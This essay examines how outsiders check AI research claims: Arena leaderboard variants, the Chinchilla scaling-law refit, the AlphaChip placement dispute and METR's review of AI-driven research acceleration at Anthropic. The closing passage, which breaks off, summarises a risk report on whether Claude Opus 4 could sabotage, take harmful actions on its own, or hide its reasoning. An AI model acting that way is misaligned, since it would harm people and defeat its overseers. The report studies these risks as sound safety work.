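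The old *Chatbot Arena Policy* claimed that anyone could audit the leaderboard using public data, and the 2026 version repeats the claim. That isn't possible for private tests, because readers don't know how many variants a developer tried. Arena could largely solve this by publishing the number of variants tested and the votes each received beside every new score. Luck raises the published score most when all the variants are equally good, so readers could use those numbers to calculate an upper limit on its effect. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the limit would be about 13 points. Readers could then discount the score, and developers wouldn't have to reveal anything else about the variants they rejected.

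## Checking results without the original data: a scaling law and a chip-design system

Critics of Arena could work from public voting records, but many companies publish a paper and keep the data behind it, so outsiders have to check the result using what the paper reveals. Critics have tried this with two influential results from Google's AI laboratories. One is a formula for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data, which outsiders corrected two years after publication by reading numbers off a chart. The other is an AI system for laying out computer chips, which people have argued about since 2021.

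### How to split a computing budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In the early 2020s most developers favoured size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google's Gopher had 280 billion, and both learned from about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that such models were much too big for the amount of text they had seen. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways:

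1. They trained each size of model on several amounts of text, then found which size had the lowest error at each level of computing power.
2. They fixed nine computing budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the best size for each budget.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final results of all these runs.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the added loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

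Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling the model's size on a fixed budget halves the text it can learn from. At the best split, a slightly larger model would reduce the first penalty by as much as the lost text would increase the second. The best model size therefore grows in proportion to C^a, where C is the computing budget and a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

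The first two methods gave values for a of 0.50 and 0.49, and the formula gave 0.46. A 2020 scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues had given 0.73. With ten times the computing power, a developer following Kaplan would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. A developer following Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times.

They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same computing power as Gopher but scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The 20-to-1 ratio became a widely used rule of thumb.

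### Reading 240 data points off a chart

The paper plotted the individual training runs on a chart whose file stored each dot's position and colour as exact values. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted those values. A dot's position gave the model's size and computing budget, and its colour gave the loss.

The reconstruction was imperfect because the colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the losses to an accuracy of about 0.01, and one axis had no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues could recover only 245 of the more than 400 runs. They excluded five with unusually high losses, whose models had been trained on very little text for their size, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

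The last two rows of the table apply each set of constants to the budget that Gopher and Chinchilla shared.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best model for the budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
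| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The original constants imply an optimal model a little over half the size of Chinchilla. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also rises with the budget under these constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues summarise it as about 70. The refitted constants imply almost exactly the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, and are consistent with the other two methods.

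The original confidence interval was also suspiciously narrow. The 80% interval for *a* ran from 0.454 to 0.455, a width of 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 0.046 wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 46 times narrower needs 46², or 2,116, times as many runs, which is about 500,000. (Besiroglu and colleagues give 600,000 because they round 46 up to 50.) Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500.

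### Software that stopped too early

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, publicly explained that his team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which constants fit best, but with hundreds of runs it makes each improvement hundreds of times smaller. The fitting software adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps barely reduce the error, so it stopped too soon.

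The same fault explains the narrow interval. To measure uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to 100 random subsets of the data. Each time, the software stopped after barely moving from its starting values, so the 100 answers were nearly identical.

Rounding had made the published formula look even worse. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%. Restoring the missing digits removed most of the visible misfit, but the formula's recommended model size was still wrong.

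Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the formula favoured smaller models than their other methods did. They attributed this to a slight curve in the data and to a fitting rule that gives little weight to outlying runs. Their explanation was sensible, but most of the difference came from the software setting, which stopped the fit early. This was an error, since nobody would defend it as a choice of method, but it doesn't look like distortion, because it made the formula disagree with the team's other methods and with Chinchilla itself.

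The advice to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter held up. Putting the five excluded runs back gives 25.6, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still held when its inputs were altered in several ways. The faulty constants would also have made little difference at Chinchilla's compute budget, because loss changes slowly near the best split between parameters and tokens. According to the refitted formula, a developer who followed them could have reached the same loss with about 11% less computing power by using the best split instead.

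The refit did not support the precision originally reported. At 10²⁶ operations, over 170 times Chinchilla's budget, the refitted formula is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that narrowing this range before a training run of that size could save a meaningful share of its cost.

The disagreement with Kaplan came largely from other analysis choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* describes two attempts to explain it. One team attributed much of the gap to Kaplan's decision to leave out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. Another attributed it to the computation required by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and whether researchers tuned the optimiser separately for each model size.

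The rule also leaves out the cost of running a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. Small models cost less to run, so developers now deliberately train them on far more text than the rule recommends.

### A claim about chip layouts

In June 2021, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google reported in Nature that an AI system, which Google later named AlphaChip, could place the large components of a chip. These components, called macros, include memory arrays. A section of a chip, known as a block, can contain hundreds of macros along with huge numbers of tiny components. Designers have to place the macros so that the rest will fit and the wires will be short. Mirhoseini's team claimed that in under six hours the system produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers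 on all key measures, including power, performance and area.

The system learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and an older algorithm then positions clusters of small components around them. A program scores the layout with a "proxy cost", which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion, and the system learns to lower this cost. The layout's real quality becomes clear only after commercial software has placed the small components and routed the wires.

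Google compared the system with human designers and two older methods, RePlAce and simulated annealing. RePlAce is an academic program. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes many small random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

The main results covered five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. Those designs are proprietary, so nobody outside Google could rerun the comparison. Google released code in January 2022 that it calls fully open source, but it supplied two important functions only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. The code came with one public test circuit, a processor called Ariane.

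Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what the two functions did, wrote their own version of simulated annealing and tested everything on public chip designs. Annealing and commercial software both beat Google's system. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had not run the method described in Nature. The team then changed its set-up, repeated the work and published the results in late 2025 as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

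| Choice | Nature paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None | Google's own pre-trained model |
| Computing power | 16 graphics processors, 512 programs collecting experience | 8 and 26 | 8 and 256, with longer runs |
| Length of training | Until learning levelled off, according to Google | Cut short on at least four circuits, according to Google | Up to twice the length Google suggests, with retries |
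| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

### Testing Google's objections

The most serious objection was that the 2023 test left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had not been trained on any games. In the Nature paper, a system without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. Cheng and colleagues answered that Google's code came without pre-training scripts, and that the code's documentation reported equally good or better results on Ariane without pre-training. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training only means running the system on several examples.

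In August 2024 Google released a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which made a direct test possible. The model usually beat the version without pre-training, and it succeeded on a circuit with 532 macros where training from scratch failed, so Google was right that pre-training helps. But annealing still achieved the lowest proxy cost in six of nine combinations of circuit and technology. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and the system's most prominent critic, complains that Google hasn't disclosed the pre-training data, so they might include the test circuits. If they did, that would have helped Google's system in this test, so it can't explain why annealing did better.

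The objection about computing power now looks weaker. Cheng and colleagues cite a paper by Google researchers in which adding more collecting programs speeds up training without improving the result. They also ran the system on Google's own version of Ariane, for which Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 (lower is better). They got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, so it is hard to argue that they were running the system badly. Annealing did better than both, at 0.750.

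Google was right that its system did not depend on a starting layout from commercial software. The 2023 study had found that wires were up to 10% shorter when the system received such a layout, which suggested that the software was partly responsible for the results. Goldie and colleagues replied that the comparison was contrived because the critics had placed every component in one corner, which ruined a preparatory step that groups the small components. When Google removed the starting layout properly on one TPU block, wire length hardly changed. In the new San Diego experiments, wires were slightly shorter without a starting layout.

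The two sides also disagree about baselines. Goldie and colleagues think it unfair to compare their method with secret commercial software released years later. They describe a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. Google's system beat one commercial product by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Luck alone would rarely produce such scores, but licence terms prevented Google from publishing the comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of one commercial tool on a single circuit and found them similar, so newer software probably doesn't explain their results. The tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. On one large design it took 20 minutes, while annealing took 11 hours and the pre-trained system took 64 hours.

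Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human designers still outperform AlphaChip. Their evidence is stronger for wire length, where annealing beat the pre-trained system in seven of nine cases, than for timing, which measures whether signals arrive fast enough. They count six cases in which the pre-trained system had better total timing than annealing, but their table shows at most five. The timing results are also very noisy. When they trained the system from scratch nine times on one circuit, the total timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Neither a single run per circuit nor results from five TPU blocks can settle which method is better on timing.

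The proxy cost correlated only weakly with the final results among 30 layouts of one circuit. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for timing, where 1 would be a perfect match. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar calculation in the 2023 study because it included only layouts with a low proxy cost, which does tend to weaken a correlation. They add that a weakly correlated proxy can still be useful. But if the proxy predicts the finished chip's quality poorly, annealing's lower proxy cost isn't strong evidence of a better chip.

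### Accusations and two reviews at Nature

Markov's *The False Dawn* (2023) combined the San Diego results with an unpublished study by a second team at Google. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published a peer-reviewed version in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

Several of his criticisms concern facts that readers can check. The Nature paper didn't give the number or sizes of the macros in its TPU blocks. Its figure of "under six hours" left out the 48 hours of pre-training. When it compared its system with annealing, it didn't report the measures of finished chips that it used elsewhere. It also gave little information about the human designers or how hard they had tried. These omissions make the claim harder to assess.

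He also alleges cherry-picking, misreporting and probable contamination of the test data. A former Google researcher, whom the company dismissed in 2022, alleged fraud in a wrongful-termination lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and cite a court declaration that the researcher told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence. The public experiments don't establish fraud, because a method can lose to annealing on public circuits even if its results on private ones were reported honestly.

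Almost everyone involved has an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work. They say Markov was a senior employee at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he was an undisclosed co-author of the second Google team's study. Google had refused to publish that study after an internal committee found that its experiments didn't support its conclusions. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego study, helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten.

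Nature's reviewers approved the paper in 2021. On 20 September 2023 the journal added a note warning that critics had questioned the performance claims, and began an investigation with a second round of peer review. A commentary that Nature had printed alongside the paper was retracted by its author. In April 2024, according to Goldie and colleagues, a senior editor told them privately that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 Nature removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors.

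Goldie and colleagues present the outcome as a complete vindication. Markov replies that the addendum mostly repeats old arguments and adds results from one more proprietary block. The second review is evidence that the editors found no reason to retract or formally correct the paper. But other researchers still don't have the TPU blocks, so they can't check the central comparison.

Google's strongest remaining evidence is that it uses the system. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU, and seven in another Google processor. Markov suggests that Google may be using its own product for the sake of appearances. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project, and they are more convincing on this point. But a layout can be good enough to manufacture without being better than what annealing or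 newer commercial software would have produced. Google has also changed its production system since 2021, so its recent use is weaker evidence about the version in the paper.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders of the Nature claims. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results, but they didn't supply any. Other researchers have continued to build on the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but notes that it needs a great many attempts to learn.

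### Why only one dispute closed

The Chinchilla chart contained most of what a critic needed. Each run could be described by three numbers, 240 runs were enough to expose the error, and the refit took very little computing power. AlphaChip's results can't be checked in the same way, because a table of wire lengths and timing results doesn't reveal the circuit that produced them. The San Diego team could only test the method on other circuits, so Google could always reply that its own were different.

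Both sides of the Chinchilla dispute also agreed that the right constants were those that best fitted the same runs, and anyone could calculate which set fitted better. The first two methods provided a second check. In the AlphaChip dispute, by contrast, the two sides disagree about which circuits, baselines and computing budgets are fair.

Borgeaud's explanation identified the error behind the suspicious result. His team could admit the mistake more easily than Google's chip researchers could, because the correction brought the formula into line with the paper's main advice and nobody had accused the team of fraud. The chip researchers would be conceding their central claim during a lawsuit.

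The two teams also communicated poorly. Google engineers answered many of the San Diego team's questions, but Goldie and Mirhoseini say they learned of the 2023 paper only after it came out. They also say they have asked more than ten times, without success, for the files needed to repeat the paper's 45-nanometre tests. The 12-nanometre files are also confidential, so Google had grounds to complain about missing data. The San Diego team has since published new 7-nanometre test circuits, and outsiders have reproduced its annealing results.

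A fair test would be simple. Google and its critics could agree in advance on the circuits, the computing budget, the number of repeated runs and how to measure the quality of a finished chip. Specialists in each method could then tune it. The circuits should include the original TPU blocks, which are more than five years old. If Google still considers them too sensitive to publish, a neutral team could run the comparison under a confidentiality agreement.

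## How much Anthropic's progress has accelerated

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a neutral team from METR worked inside Anthropic and examined its confidential data. The team wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

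In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public argument relies heavily on benchmark scores.

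### From many benchmarks to one index

A benchmark that challenged the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026, so no single benchmark can show whether progress has sped up. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

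score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when C equals D, and a determines how quickly scores change as the gap between C and D grows. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2, and that a is 1 for both.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
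|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Second | 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Third | 5 | 99% | 95% |

Each new model is two units better than the last. But on the easy benchmark, the first improvement added 22 points and the second only four, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would think progress had almost stopped. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Arena's ratings also rely on overlap.

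The index is very sensitive to small score changes near the top of a benchmark. Under this formula, moving from 98% to 99% counts as much as moving from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can change the index a lot. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR acknowledges Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

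The index's scale can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't, if a point near the top represents less real improvement than a point near the bottom. Gregory Lewis raises the same objection to benchmark scales. Doubling every index value wouldn't affect the result, because the rate of progress would double in both periods and their ratio would stay the same.

### Dividing one slope by another

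METR found that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, replots METR's chart and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose Anthropic's best model scored 100 in October 2023, 130 in October 2025 and 159 in October 2026. The score rose by 15 points a year over the first two years and by 29 in the third, so the ratio is 29/15, or 1.93. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR put its result in similar terms, finding that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

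The middle reading affects both slopes. If the October 2025 model should have scored 135 instead of 130, the earlier rate becomes 17.5 points a year and the later one 24. The ratio falls from 1.93 to 1.37, although the first and last readings haven't changed.

Dividing by an uncertain number also explains why METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it. If the later rate is 29 and the earlier one is 15, give or take three points, the ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 2.4.

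The table compares METR's main result with the alternatives.

| Analysis | Acceleration | Difference from the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | None |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Lacks the newest internal models |
| All developers | 1.4 | Includes other companies' models |
| dprkay's refit | 1.63, plus a jump | Treats part of the gain as a single step |
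| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Changes the assumptions |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Also draws on interviews and redacted evidence |

### New models, a jump and a question of dates

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of them are code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, their training runs finished between July and October. Models at the end of a trend strongly affect its slope, so it isn't surprising that a few of them moved the estimate.

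The models may also be less independent than they look. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date on METR's chart with a public model, and the scores within each pair are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. dprkay takes this to mean that both models in each pair come from the same pre-trained model. If so, each pair provides less information about the trend than two unrelated models would, and an analysis that treated the paired models as independent would produce too narrow an interval.

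The newer internal models do help settle whether Mythos caused a single jump in scores while progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they rule this out, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. An analyst with only the public models could still argue for it, because Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger family than its Opus models and scored much higher.

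A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay found that the data fit quite well if Mythos brought a substantial jump and progress then continued at 1.63 times its earlier rate. The difference matters for forecasts, which can't assume that a single jump will repeat. With a rate of 15 points a year before the jump, progress at 1.63 times that rate would add about 24 points in the next year, while METR's ratio would add about 29.

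The slope also depends on how the models are dated. METR dated internal models by when Anthropic's staff gained access to them, which makes sense for a study of research inside the company, since staff can use a model before the public can. But this could exaggerate the acceleration if older models are dated by their public release. In the invented example, suppose the model that scored 159 reached staff in October 2026 but would not reach the public until December. Using release dates, the 29-point gain would take 14 months instead of 12, which lowers the later rate to about 25 points a year and the ratio to 1.66. The delay before release doesn't matter if every model is dated by staff access.

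### Including other developers

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If tuning raised competitors' earlier scores a lot, past progress would look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

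A simpler possibility is that other developers sped up before October 2025. Including their models would then raise the earlier rate and lower the ratio, even if every score is accurate. In that case, 1.9 would measure the change at Anthropic and 1.4 the change across the industry.

METR's alternative analysis choices give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which means progress is nearly three times as fast. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the alternatives lower the bottom of the range much more than they raise the top. Doubts about the analysis therefore mostly suggest a smaller acceleration.

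That doesn't make 1.1 as believable as 1.9, since some of the alternatives may fit the scores less well. But the confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of index, the models included, their dates or where the trend breaks.

### Was the earlier period unusually slow?

METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The period may only look slow because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the measured acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may really have progressed slowly before October 2025. That would make the acceleration real but less remarkable, since some of it would be the company catching up.

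This distinction affects how Anthropic decides whether it has met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

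The policy's baseline is stricter than METR's. METR divided the current rate by the trend for the whole earlier period, while the policy requires dividing by the fastest rate Anthropic sustained in that period. If that rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, the current rate of 29 is only 1.6 times as fast. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so its threshold can be met before a measured ratio reaches two.

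The estimate of 1.9 can't show whether the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, because a doubling is well within its interval. Whether to conclude that it has therefore depends on the burden of proof, as it did with Claude Opus 4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR took a cautious view of older models, calling it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

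### From faster scores to faster research

Benchmark scores can rise faster without researchers working faster, for example if a company spends more on training, hires more people, finds a better training method or concentrates on skills that benchmarks measure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this highly uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

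The 80% figure is a judgment about October 2026, not an average for the whole year. The reasons for it are largely redacted, and it can't be calculated from the public index scores, because they contain no information about who or what improved the models.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's figures of a twofold speed-up, 80% of it attributed to AI, to estimate that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches the result of treating the causes as multipliers, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Attributing 80% of the extra progress to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. They don't multiply 2 by 80%, which would give 1.6 and wrongly credit AI with part of the progress that was happening anyway.

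They conclude that AI is speeding up progress five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. But METR's uncertainty about the total acceleration also affects this conclusion. If the total is only 1.3 times, AI's part is about 1.2 times, and if the total is 3 times, AI's part is about 2.4 times. Both figures assume that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI instead caused just over half of a doubling, its part would be about 1.4 times.

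Cotra works in the other direction and asks how much AI must speed up researchers to double overall progress. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods, which make the same compute go further. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
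2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more labour than starting it. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about 10 times.

A figure of 2.5 to 3 in the first step makes sense if better methods used to account for half to two-thirds of overall progress. Suppose capabilities grew by 10 units a year, five from compute and five from methods. If growth doubles to 20 units a year and compute still adds five, methods must add 15, three times as many as before.

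Cotra notes that her answer is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's employees report. This agreement does little to confirm their report, because her method can give anything from 2 to 25 times within METR's own range of uncertainty. With the same assumptions and before the adjustment in the third step, an acceleration of 1.3 times requires about 2 to 2.6 times as much labour, while an acceleration of 3 times requires 16 to 25 times as much.

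The calculation shows that a large gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. But it assumes that the acceleration is real and that AI caused it, so it isn't further evidence for either claim.

### Reports of working 12 times faster

The figure of 12 comes mainly from informal Slack polls of employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

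METR considers these answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae, two of its reasons are that people put little effort into their answers and that speeding up an individual doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Someone who does half of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the usual speed finishes all of it only about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). If the slow half consists of waiting for experiments, a better coding model won't speed it up.

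The question is also hard to answer because employees have to imagine doing today's work without AI, when they might not have attempted much of it. Suppose an engineer has AI build ten small tools that would each have taken a day by hand. The engineer has saved ten days if the team needed all ten, but only one day if the team would have built just the most useful one without AI.

METR had raised similar problems in May 2026, when it reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the size of the sample, the framing of the questions and METR's own research on how badly people judge such gains.

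That research includes a randomised trial from 2025, in which experienced programmers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well. They could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

The programmers' estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80 = 1.49). An error of that size would only reduce a reported 12-fold gain to about eightfold, so the trial doesn't refute the polls. But the error in the polls could be much larger, because the programmers were judging tasks they had just finished, while Anthropic's employees were comparing their present work with a version of their job that no longer exists. The trial also used models from early 2025, so it doesn't show that current models slow anyone down.

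METR reported newer data on programmers in February 2026, but selection had become a serious problem. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no gain. METR thought that, because of this selection, the data probably understated the benefit of AI. The polls are more likely to overstate it, so neither gives a reliable figure for how much faster a researcher now works.

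Anthropic reported in its post *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures how much code was merged, not how good it was.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to these separate questions were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. A team willing to lose 40% of its people seems to believe that the remaining 60% with AI would achieve at least as much as the full team without it. That implies a productivity gain of about 1.7 times (1 / 0.6). If AI made people 12 times as productive, a team should be willing to give up more than 90% of its staff.

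The comparison is rough because the two companies use different models, and people may be reluctant to propose removing their colleagues, even in a survey. These answers are also opinions, but they suggest that researchers give much lower figures when they have to weigh AI against something else they value.

### Did reasoning training arrive late?

In November 2026, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offered an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't involve help from AI, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the rate of progress at the frontier had already doubled once, in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models drove that change. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models didn't shift in the same way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

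On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The public Epoch index shows both speedups, so the argument doesn't depend on METR's confidential data. This reading would also help explain the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can adopt a better way of training without increasing its total training compute any faster. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 also fits nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began.

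They differ over what has kept progress fast since then. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and it had access to Anthropic's reinforcement learning data, which outsiders lack. But nostalgebraist's comparison shows that a sustained doubling doesn't establish AI as the cause. OpenAI's faster progress also lasted, and it began when coding agents were too weak to explain it. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be better evidence for METR's explanation, since OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents heavily too.

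Zvi finds METR's conclusion unsurprising and consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He was more surprised that METR hadn't expected it. By his account, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic had already put the factor at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi also stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR is less sure of this than of the acceleration, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

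NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team didn't fully agree among themselves. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its scaling policy.

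Anthropic could make the benchmark estimate much easier to check by publishing the index scores of its internal models from before October 2025, with the dates staff first used them. Those models are no longer at the frontier, so their scores should reveal little to competitors. The scores would show whether progress in the earlier period was as slow as it appears from the public models.

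## Outside review of evidence the public cannot see

A company that won't publish its evidence can still show it to outside experts, who report whether the company's conclusions follow from it. METR has done such reviews for Anthropic several times since 2025, each covering all or part of a risk report, which is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are.

### Sabotage reports for Claude Opus 4 and 4.6

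In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its general claims about Opus 4 were that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

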